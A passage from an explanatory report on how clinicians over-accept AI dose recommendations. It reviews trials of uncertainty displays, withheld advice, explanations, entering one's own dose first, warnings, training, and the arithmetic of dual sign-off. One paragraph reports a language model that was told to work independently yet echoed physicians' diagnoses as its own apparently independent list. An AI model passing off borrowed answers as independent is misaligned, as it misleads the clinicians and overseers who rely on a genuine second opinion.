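A second kind of uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. It is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty from noise in the data is called aleatoric, though Wahid and colleagues note that some researchers now question the division. A model built mainly from patients on general wards may have little basis for dosing someone with severe burns. Wahid and colleagues give the example of software for outlining head and neck tumours that was trained on few salivary gland cancers. More data from similar patients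 can fill such a gap. Until then the program ought to show a wide range for these patients, but it may instead show a narrow range around a wrong dose.

Wrong inputs cause a different problem, because the software can show a narrow range around a wrong estimate. Suppose the man who weighs 80 kg but is recorded as 100 kg needs vancomycin, and the software assumes that clearance rises in proportion to weight (real models also depend heavily on kidney function). His true clearance is 4 litres an hour, but the software estimates 5 from the false weight and recommends 2,500 mg a day to reach an exposure of 500. Because it has plenty of data on 100 kg men with normal kidneys, it shows a narrow clearance range of 4.5 to 5.5 litres an hour, which gives an exposure between 455 and 556. That whole range is inside the target, but his actual exposure will be 625.

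The software calculates the dose correctly for the weight entered, but that weight is wrong, and the narrow range may make the physician less likely to question the dose. A later blood level would lead the software to correct the vancomycin dose, but the wrong weight would stay in the record and could still affect the patient's insulin or heparin doses. To catch the error before the first dose, someone has to weigh the patient, or the software has to compare the entry with an earlier weight.

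### A trial with pharmacists

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to displayed uncertainty comes from a routine pharmacy task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photograph of a filled bottle matched a reference picture of the correct drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it.

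Fifteen participants saw a simple AI display, with ticks and crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw a histogram. The program had analysed each photograph 50 times using dropout, and the histogram showed how much the estimates varied. A green peak meant high confidence, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant low confidence.

The program is normally right about 98% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. It misidentified the pills in 21 of the 100 bottles. In three of these, its advice was still right because the bottle contained the wrong drug and the program recommended rejecting it. Its advice was wrong for the other 18, and 16 of those were false alarms.

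| Drug in the bottle | AI's advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct decisions without histogram | Correct decisions with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Without AI, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs and accepted 94.6% of the right ones. These figures are only a rough baseline, because that part of the trial used different bottles.

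Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to approve a wrong drug, but they had very little data on this. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so each percentage in the second row describes 30 decisions, and the groups made 23 and 25 correct decisions. The first row has 330 decisions per group and gives better evidence that pharmacists with the histogram caught more wrong drugs, but the AI's advice was good in those cases.

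Pharmacists who saw the histogram also rejected more of the bottles that the AI had correctly approved (53 of 900, compared with 7 of 900 among those who did not see it). Over all 100 bottles, they were slightly less accurate (93.1% compared with 94.2%). Wrong drugs would be much rarer in a real pharmacy. In 1,000 bottles, the histogram would lead pharmacists to reject about 50 more sound bottles and catch less than one more wrong drug, if 15 bottles contained the wrong drug, the AI's advice was always right and pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial. The extra rejections could still be worthwhile if a second look takes seconds and the wrong drug is dangerous.

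Pharmacists who saw the histogram followed the AI's advice less often in three of the four situations, including the one in which good advice was most common. This seems to fit the data better than Lester and colleagues' suggestion that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious, so that they rejected more bottles whatever the AI advised. Their suggestion doesn't fit the last row of the table, where pharmacists with the histogram accepted more bottles.

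#### Time, attention and trust

Pharmacists with the histogram decided about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster in all four situations, which is surprising because they had an extra graph to read. They were also younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43 in the other group. With 15 people in each group, the age gap could account for some or all of the difference in speed.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, analysed eye movements from the same trial. Pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds with the histogram, and 0.80 seconds both with the simpler display and without AI. The histogram seems to have made them look a little longer at the pills, even though they took less time overall.

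Less reassuringly, pharmacists looked last at the photograph of the filled bottle in only 24% of checks with the histogram, compared with 48% with the simpler display. In 51% of checks with the histogram, they looked last at the histogram itself, which is more output from the same AI program, whereas the pills are evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. A pharmacist may have decided by looking at the pills and then glanced at the graph, or she may have relied on the graph to decide.

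Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler display because the histogram may overload pharmacists, but Lester and colleagues favour the histogram because it may prevent a dangerous mistake. Both could be right about their own measure, and the trial was too small to show which matters more.

The participants also rated their trust in the AI after each bottle. Kim et al. (2025) found that the uncertainty information significantly increased trust. The group that trusted the AI more therefore also went against its advice more often, which is another reason not to use trust ratings to measure over-acceptance. The trade publication Drug Topics (2026), reporting on these results, adds that a single AI error reduced trust by much more than several correct decisions raised it.

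Even this limited benefit may not carry over to doses. The pharmacists had a reference picture of the correct pills on the screen and needed about five seconds to compare the two. A physician who sees a wide range around a dose of 50 units has no such reference, so she has to look for a weight, a meal chart or a recent glucose reading. She may not do that search, even if the display would prompt her to take a quick second look.

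People also differ in whether they act on a warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studied uncertainty cues in a language model's answers, but not in clinical dosing. Some participants used cues on individual words to decide what to check. Others simply trusted the AI, and some noticed that its stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers.

### Withholding doubtful advice

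A program could withhold its recommendation when its uncertainty is high. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They have mostly tested it on old data, assuming that clinicians who receive no advice decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states.

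The clinicians treated patients described on a screen, all hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, or none: pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics (drugs that remove fluid); and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. Every clinician first saw three patients without AI, then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed all its scores, right or wrong. For the other 134, it hid the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". About 11% of the hidden scores were correct ones, which the researchers included so that the selection would not be perfect.

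The results below concern only the conditions for which the AI's score was potentially harmful, and which it therefore either showed or withheld.

| Measure | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

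Wrong advice made clinicians give more unneeded treatments and leave out more needed ones. Withholding that advice removed almost all of the increase in unneeded treatments but none of the increase in omissions. When the AI left the decision to them, clinicians omitted 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they omitted without AI, so they did not simply go back to their own judgement.

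Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing AI score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, so that clinicians gave less thought to the others. The second explanation applies only when software shows some of its advice and hides the rest, for example by showing a fluid rate but hiding the vasopressor rate.

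Experience with decision support may help. The 78 clinicians who had used it before omitted 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments with AI than without it, compared with 13 points more among the other clinicians. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference in omissions statistically, so the finding only warrants further study.

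The evidence that withholding reduced harm overall is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested each form of AI against no AI and did not report a test comparing 55% with 50%. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later omissions in both groups. But the experiment gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers decided what to hide by looking up the correct diagnosis. Real software must rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would hide more good advice and show some wrong advice that it had rated as low in uncertainty.

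If clinicians treated doses in the same way, some might respond to a missing insulin recommendation by leaving the patient on yesterday's dose, or to a missing vancomycin recommendation by delaying the next dose. The experiment did not test this, but an omitted dose can be as harmful as a wrong one, and counting only the bad recommendations that the software avoided would miss that harm.

### Why an explanation may not lead to more scrutiny

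A physician might catch a wrong dose by reading the explanation, noticing that the reasoning doesn't fit the patient, and rejecting the dose. This fails if she doesn't read the explanation, if the reasoning looks sound even though the dose is wrong, or if she trusts the dose more simply because it comes with an explanation.

Only one of the experiments on scrutiny used exact doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* analysed where 19 of the intensive care doctors in Festor's simulation looked. Beside its fluid and noradrenaline doses, the AI screen showed four explanations at once:

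- how much better the software rated its recommendation than the alternatives
- how changes in dose would alter the predicted risk of death
- the five patient characteristics that had counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the software

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes hold still) compared with 704 when it was safe. According to the paper, almost all of this extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose from an average of 75 to 94, but with only 19 doctors this could easily have been chance. The study was too small to show whether doctors look at explanations more when the advice is unsafe.

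A more important limitation is that the explanations were identical for safe and unsafe doses. A doctor who studied the explanation for a huge vasopressor dose to find out what had gone wrong read the same text that accompanied the sensible dose. She might have noticed that the reasoning didn't support such an extreme number, but the text gave her no new information about the error. The experiment can show whether doctors looked at the explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether good explanations would have helped them.

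The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but how useful a doctor found a particular type did not correlate with how often she looked at it. They blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the patient, chart and monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been reading the AI's material less closely than the clinical data.

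#### When an explanation increases reliance

A small study with a different task found that explanations made people follow advice more. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked health workers to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future, then showed them an AI's prediction and let them revise their estimate. Each participant assessed one patient with only the prediction and another with an explanation as well. The explanation marked the conditions in the patient's history that had influenced the prediction, and conditions absent from it that would have changed the prediction.

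The median weight of advice was 0 for the bare prediction, so at least half of the participants ignored it completely. With the explanation, the median was 0.31. Because the researchers counted the AI's prediction as 100%, someone who had first estimated the risk at 40% would typically have moved to about 59%.

The explanation influenced participants even though most were dissatisfied with it. One doctor complained that the display showed too much and slowed her decision. Participants' stated trust, confidence and intention to use the system did not differ significantly between the two versions.

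The AI was right about every patient in this study, so moving toward its prediction was an improvement. The same movement toward a wrong prediction would have been over-acceptance, and the study did not test whether the explanation would have helped participants notice the mistake. Only 5 of the 28 people in the analysis were doctors, and 20 were nurses. The formula also did not account for the direction of a change, so a participant who lowered her estimate after the AI predicted a heart attack would have counted as following its advice.

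This seems to conflict with the larger dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which an explanation did not detectably change how far doctors shifted their doses. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. A bare prediction that a patient will have a heart attack gives a nurse little reason to revise her estimate, and an explanation gives her one. An intensive care doctor who sees a proposed noradrenaline rate already knows what it means and roughly why someone might choose it, so a list of five patient characteristics adds less information.

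Neither experiment shows that explanations help clinicians reject wrong doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* cites a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations failed to stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. It also cites a study of non-clinicians in which both good and bad explanations increased the AI's influence. If that holds for dosing, adding explanations to a hospital's software could make clinicians more likely to accept both right and wrong doses.

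### Which dosing errors a display could expose

A range can show that a dose rests on too little information about the patient, as in the vancomycin example before the blood level is known. Disagreement among models can show that the answer depends on which earlier patients the developers used. Neither will reveal an incorrect body weight that every model uses, a dose that a nurse has given but not recorded, or a meal that the patient has refused.

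An explanation could better help a physician catch a false weight if it displayed the inputs. A physician who reads "50 units, based on a weight of 100 kg" while standing beside a man who plainly weighs much less has a fair chance of noticing the error. She might still miss it, as the students in the prescribing experiment did when they opened the right page and prescribed the dangerous medicine anyway. But she can compare the weight with the man in front of her, which she can't do with a probability or a ranking of influential past cases.

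None of the experiments described here measured whether showing a range changes the dose a clinician signs for. The pharmacists accepted or rejected bottles, Jabbour's clinicians chose treatments without doses, and the intensive care doctors saw explanations but were not compared with a group that saw none. The radiotherapy software studied by Niraula and colleagues showed uncertainty beside its doses, but the study did not test the effect of showing it.

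An experiment to settle the question would give physicians the same recommendations with and without a range and record the exact doses they chose. Some wrong doses would need a wide range, to test whether the warning works, and others a narrow one, like the 2,500 mg of vancomycin for the man with the false weight. If physicians accepted the wrong doses with narrow ranges more often when the range was shown than when it was not, the display would be causing harm that an average over all errors could hide. A hospital that sent only the most uncertain doses to a second person would have a similar problem, because it would not send the vancomycin dose.

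## Changing how the first clinician decides

Besides showing the physician a range or an explanation with the dose, a hospital can change what she has to do before she signs, such as entering her own dose before she sees the software's recommendation. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion without much thought. Most experiments on these steps concern diagnosis or tasks outside medicine, so the steps' effect on dosing is largely inferred.

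Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. All three groups of users could see the AI's explanations, and they over-relied on the AI less than people who saw explanations without forcing. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But forcing can also make people rely less on the AI when it is right, as happened in a forcing experiment described in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

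### Entering a dose before seeing the AI's

A physician who enters 40 units before seeing the software's recommendation of 50 can compare the two doses. Entering a dose first is meant to counter two causes of over-acceptance, anchoring on the software's number and having no view of one's own.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, compared the two orders directly by randomising 240 trainee teachers to three groups. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Another saw the advice first, answered, and then reviewed the answer. The third worked without AI. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading.

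When the advice was misleading, trainees who had answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. If 50% of the other trainees had been correct (a figure chosen for illustration), about 66% of those who answered first would have been. When the advice was sound, trainees who had answered first did slightly worse, with 0.82 times the odds, though this could have been chance. If 50% of the others had again been correct, 45% of those who answered first would have been, with a confidence interval from 37% to 53%. Yan did not design the experiment to show that the two orders are equally good when the advice is right.

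That gap matters for dosing because most dose recommendations are sound. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, shifts of this size would lead clinicians to answer correctly on fewer than two more of those 10, and on about 50 fewer of the other 990. Missing a slightly better dose usually does less harm than accepting a dangerous one, so the change might still be worthwhile, but a hospital would need both numbers to judge.

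#### Who goes first in diagnosis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote their answers first, pasted them into the program with the case, and then kept or revised them. The program also compared the physician's answers with its own and criticised each diagnosis.

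Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before seeing the AI's output, the second group had scored 75% using ordinary reference sources. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the output first scored 8.9% higher than the others, a statistically significant difference.

The trial contained no planted errors, and the AI working alone averaged 87%. It therefore shows what each order achieves when the advice is mostly good, but it did not directly test whether answering first protects physicians from bad advice. Physicians who answered first scored lower on the diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI in 12 cases (8%) and higher in 52. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the changes in either direction may have come from looking at the case again.

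The physicians' answers also seem to have influenced the AI. The program was told to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's supposedly independent list with the physician's own diagnoses in 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the list in 48% of cases when the AI had received them, and in 3% when it had not. If a hospital asks a physician to enter her dose first, it should withhold that dose from a language model until the model has produced its own. Otherwise the model may return her 40 units to her as an apparently independent opinion.

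#### Experiments in which forcing failed

Other results are discouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring physicians to make an independent assessment took extra time but did not help them detect AI malfunctions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

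One possible explanation is that a person's own answer helps only if it is accurate enough to reveal the software's mistake. Yan's scenarios contained the evidence that the misleading advice did not account for. A physician choosing a vasopressor rate often has no such evidence until the patient responds. For vancomycin, she may be unable to estimate the patient's clearance without the program, so her first dose would be a rough guess that she ought to revise.

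### What a recorded first dose shows

If the chart contains only a signed dose of 45 units, nobody can tell whether the software influenced it. If it also contains the dose the physician entered before seeing the recommendation, the hospital can calculate her weight of advice. The hospital could then check how far prescribers had moved toward recommendations that later proved wrong.

After recording 40, she can still change it to 50. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had given their own estimates weeks earlier, and some still abandoned correct ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered questions alone before seeing the model's answers. When the model was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answers 92% of the time if they saw no support for the model's answer in the sources it cited, but only 35% of the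 time if they judged that at least one source supported it. Supporting sources also raised the adoption of correct answers from 34% to 77%.

The sources may not have caused all of this difference, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a dosing program could easily cite real support for a wrong dose. For example, it could correctly cite a guideline that recommends half a unit of insulin per kilogram but use an incorrect weight of 100 kg for the man.

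A shared error is worse because it can make the record look reassuring. If the physician also uses the false weight, the chart shows matching doses of 50 units from two apparently independent sources. Entering a dose first would help here only if it led her to check the weight.

Clinicians in a hurry can treat the step as a formality and enter yesterday's dose or any number that opens the next screen. After some months, they may also learn to predict the software's recommendation and enter that. These entries look the same in the log as carefully considered doses.

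The extra time per patient is modest. Physicians in Everett's trial averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. The 57-second difference was not significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Choosing an insulin dose is much quicker than working through a diagnosis, but if choosing and entering a dose took 20 seconds, a physician with 30 patients would need an extra ten minutes each morning. A hospital might reserve the step for starting doses and the most dangerous drugs.

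Making an assessment before seeing the AI's output may improve patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reading about imagined consultations were averse to diagnostic AI, but not when the physician looked at its output after making her own assessment.

### Leaving the dose field empty

When an order screen opens with 50 units already filled in, the physician can accept the dose with one click, while changing it takes more effort. An empty field forces her to enter a number, which is meant to keep her from accepting a dose without really deciding on it. But if the recommendation is still visible beside the field, it can still anchor her.

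Typing a dose takes only a few seconds, but it introduces typing errors, such as 500 instead of 50. The field also stops working as a check once prescribers get used to copying the number next to it. The man with the false weight would get the same 50 units whether the prescriber copied the number or clicked on it.

Making the software less directive does not necessarily improve decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this in their sepsis experiment. They gave some physicians a single recommended treatment, others two or three options to consider, and others one to three options to avoid. The less directive formats were meant to leave physicians more room for their own judgement.

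| What physicians saw | Chose one of the best treatments | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from having no AI advice. A list of options to avoid can also mislead physicians. When the software advised against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI. The list of options to consider confused some physicians, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to see what to do.

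The experiment did not test an empty field, and physicians chose between categories of treatment instead of entering doses. But it gives hospitals a reason to test one before assuming that more freedom will make physicians think harder.

### Asking for a reason

A screen can prompt the physician to explain her decision, which should make it harder to sign without thinking. But if she has to give a reason only when she overrides the software, accepting becomes the easier choice, and a physician who already fears blame for overriding now has to defend herself in writing. That could increase over-acceptance. Requiring a reason for accepting would at least make wrong advice take more effort to accept.

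Typing a short reason might take ten seconds, but prescribers could soon learn to write "clinically appropriate" or pick the first item on a menu. They might also repeat the software's reasoning. In Yan's experiment, trainees who saw misleading advice first were worse at choosing the correct reason as well as the correct plan. Every trainee had to choose a reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether requiring one helped.

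Asking for a fact that the recommendation doesn't contain would probably be more useful. The screen could ask when someone last weighed the patient and show his earlier weights with their dates, so that the physician sees 80 kg from last month beside today's 100 kg. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. By that logic, showing the physician the old weight should help more than telling her to look for it, though she could still click past it.

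### Warnings about the software's errors

Warnings are meant to counter the trust that builds up when software is usually right. A general warning takes seconds to read, but it doesn't identify the dose that needs checking. Students in the prescribing experiment received such a warning, yet the failing software still misled many of them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw a two-part prompt.

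The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second part gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a coloured light. Three language models from different developers rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. According to the trial's registration, as copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90, 80 and 55 would average 75 and give a red light, while 95, 90 and 85 would average 90 and give an orange one.

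Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group she was in. Physicians with the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Qazi and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 2 June 2026, and this version was not peer reviewed.

The abstract gives no separate result for correct advice. The prompt may have helped physicians reject wrong recommendations without rejecting good ones, or it may have made them doubt both. Half of the recommendations contained errors, so doubting all of them would often have been justified. It would be justified much less often on a ward where nearly all the doses are sound.

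The trial also can't show which part of the prompt worked. The coloured light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them three other AI assessments. If the models recognised the planted errors, a physician could have improved her score by trusting the light, without checking the case any more closely. One of the three models was GPT-5.1 itself, and all three might miss the same error, such as the man's false weight.

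Since green requires complete confidence, many sound recommendations might get an orange light, and physicians who see orange all day will probably stop noticing it. A physician may also take green as permission to sign without checking.

### What training achieves

Training can correct false beliefs about the software. A physician who learns that an insulin program has no data on meals has a reason to ask whether the patient is eating. Training is less likely to help if she already knows this but is too busy to ask, or if she checks and overlooks the problem.

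All the physicians in the 72-person trial had at least 10 hours of training in using language models, including practice in evaluating their output, so the prompt's benefit came on top of training. The 44 physicians in the earlier trial had completed a 20-hour course that, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, covered what the models can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers critically. Those who received flawed advice still did worse than the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its advice may have been larger.

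Both trials show that training of this length does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Neither had an untrained group, so they can't show how much the training helped, if at all. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that physicians may gain more from AI when they also receive training. They could do so by making better use of good advice, without becoming any better at catching errors.

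Training also takes a lot of time. A 20-hour course for 200 prescribers takes 4,000 working hours, and staff turnover means repeating it. A short online module takes less time, but people can click through it while doing something else. A course on dosing software could instead have prescribers sign a series of realistic orders, some with a false weight or a missed meal, and then show them which wrong doses they had approved. Immediate feedback may not be enough, though, because it did not reliably lower trust in Choudhury's experiment.

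## How a second signature catches errors, and when it fails

The measures described so far still rely on one physician to notice that 50 units is wrong. A hospital can instead require dual sign-off, a rule that two authorised people must approve a dose before anyone gives it. If each person misses a fifth of the dangerous doses, both will miss as few as one in 25 only if the second person is no worse than usual at spotting the doses the first missed. There are good reasons to doubt this. No published experiment seems to have tested dual sign-off on AI doses, so the arguments for and against it draw on arithmetic, methods from nuclear safety and hospital errors that did not involve AI.

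### What each kind of check can catch

Hospitals use the words "second check" for several different activities. They differ mainly in what the checker knows at the time.

| Check | Information available | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recalculation | The patient's data, but not the first answer | Wrong arithmetic, misread results, odd AI doses | False data in the record, unless the checker looks beyond it |
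| Primed check | The patient's data and the dose a colleague has approved | Doses far outside the normal range | Wrong doses that look plausible |
| Countersignature | The finished order, or a colleague's summary | Plans the senior person disagrees with | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Pharmacist review | The order, recorded weight, laboratory results and other drugs | Interactions, doses too high for the kidneys, wrong units | Facts visible only at the bedside |
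| Automatic dose limit | The dose, its unit and a few coded facts | Any dose outside the limit | Any wrong dose inside it |

A colleague who recalculates the insulin dose without seeing the physician's figure would catch an arithmetic error. But she would also get 50 units from the false weight of 100 kg, unless she weighed the man or looked up an older record. With Bayesian software, she would need a different program or her own idea of a sensible range, because running the same program again returns the same number.

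In a primed check, the colleague hears "fifty units, can you sign?" and has to think of a reason to object. The check takes a few seconds and will probably catch 500 units typed instead of 50, but it is much less likely to catch 50 typed instead of 40.

A countersignature can involve no check at all. Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, tells of a friend who countersigned a resident's note using a template which stated that he had examined the patient. She had gone to surgery before he could see her, so he was relying on what the resident had told him. Anyone reading the notes would have thought two doctors had examined her.

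Pharmacists usually see the prescriber's dose, which primes their review, but they often look at information the prescriber did not, such as a kidney test from that morning. Some hospitals require a pharmacist's review. According to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter from a book by the physician Robert Wachter, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) does not let an order go straight from the doctor's electronic signature to the nurse.

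Each check can also catch only errors made before it. PSNet, a patient safety site run by AHRQ, describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin as 8,000 mg. She took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, and the patient died minutes after the infusion. A second signature on the order would not have prevented this, because the order was correct.

### The chance that both people miss an error

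Let m1 and m2 be the shares of dangerous doses that two checkers would each miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given dangerous dose is:

m1·m2 + ρ√[m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2)]

If ρ is 0, the misses are unrelated and the chance that both people miss a wrong dose is m1·m2. If ρ is 1 and the two people have the same miss rate, they miss the same wrong doses, so the second person catches none that the first missed.

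The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each person scores 1 for every dangerous dose they miss and 0 for every one they catch, a person's average score is m, with standard deviation √[m(1−m)]. The average product of the two people's scores is the share of dangerous doses that both miss. Correlation is that share minus m1·m2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula.

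Suppose software recommends 1,000 doses, 20 of them dangerous, and a careful checker misses 20% of the dangerous ones. These figures are invented, though Lambert (2022) cites a study in which pharmacists missed 25% of wrong-drug errors in dispensing.

| Checkers | Each person's miss rate | ρ | Chance that a dangerous dose gets through | Dangerous doses that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | n/a | 20% | 4 |
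| Two | 20% | 0 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Two | 20% | 0.5 | 12% | 2.4 |
| Two | 40% | 0.5 | 28% | 5.6 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker stops only 1.6 of the 4 dangerous doses that the first checker missed. She misses 60% of those doses, although she would miss only 20% of all dangerous doses if she saw them all.

In the last row, each person checks less carefully because the other is there, and more dangerous doses get through than with one careful checker. At a correlation of 0.5, two checkers do worse than one careful person if each misses more than about 31%. If their misses were unrelated, each could miss 40% and together they would still let through only 3.2 dangerous doses. A hospital that adds a second signature therefore needs to know how good the second person is and whether the added check has changed the first person's behaviour.

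A second check can catch errors only if someone carries it out. Jones, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines*, modelled errors with an intravenous drug for which a second nurse's check was the only chance to catch a mistake. They estimated the check's effect by combining the chance that the nurse does it with the chance that she then detects the error. If nurses did 80% of the required checks and caught 80% of the errors in those, they would miss 36% of all errors, compared with 20% if they did every check.

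When the two people differ in skill, ρ has an upper limit below 1. If one misses 20% and the other 5%, the share they both miss can't exceed 5%, so ρ can't exceed about 0.46. A second checker also stops some sound doses. If each person stopped 2% of the 980 sound doses, one checker would hold up about 20 and two independent checkers about 39.

### Why two people miss the same error

Two checkers' misses can be highly correlated even if the checkers never speak to each other. Suppose 4 of the 20 dangerous doses come from a wrong patient weight in the record, and each checker misses 80% of those. The other 16 are easier to spot, and each checker misses only 5%. Each person then misses 4 of the 20 doses, or 20% overall, as before. If they work entirely separately, about 2.6 doses will get past both, compared with the 0.8 expected from multiplying their miss rates. The correlation between their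 misses is about 0.56, and it arises only because some errors are hard to spot for everyone who uses the same record. To lower it, the second person has to use different information, for example by weighing the patient.

The AI's recommendation can have the same effect if both people see it before forming a view. Wachter describes an extreme case from aviation in passages of his book reprinted on the blog Isegoria. In a flight simulator, 21 experienced airline pilots saw a warning of an engine fire, although several other indicators suggested a false alarm. All 21 decided to shut down the healthy engine, so any two of them would have agreed. Afterwards, two-thirds remembered seeing another indicator that confirmed the fire, but there had been no such indicator. A second signer may likewise be sincere but mistaken when she says she verified a dose.

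Pharmacists increasingly see AI output too. Atherton (2026), in *Dear Abby PharmD, Should I second-guess AI's Every Move?*, prints a letter from a pharmacist who has started to "just… trust" software that suggests dose adjustments for patients with poor kidney function, because it has been right so often. One letter doesn't show how common this is. But if a physician signs a dose because software proposed it, and the pharmacist approves it because similar software agrees, both signatures may rest on the same calculation.

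A junior doctor who checks a consultant's dose may doubt it but sign anyway out of deference. In Festor's simulation, a nurse talked two junior doctors out of stopping an unsafe recommendation, and a consultant could presumably do so more easily. Having the junior sign first removes the pressure to agree, but the consultant may then assume the junior has done the detailed work.

That assumption can raise both people's miss rates because each relies on the other. The physician signs faster because a pharmacist will look at the order, and the pharmacist approves faster because a physician has already signed. Each can be acting sensibly, given what they believe about the other. In the table, the higher miss rates increase the number of dangerous doses from 2.4 to 5.6.

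### Estimating dependence with a method from nuclear power

Hospitals rarely know ρ. Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants have a similar problem, because one operator's mistake can make the next more likely. Their most widely used method for handling this is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a 1983 handbook. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that a second task fails once the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026) list the equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, where k is the chance that the second task would fail by itself. The last two columns apply the equations to the dosing example, with k at 20%.

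| Dependence | Equation | Chance that the second checker also misses | Dangerous doses that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 0.8 |
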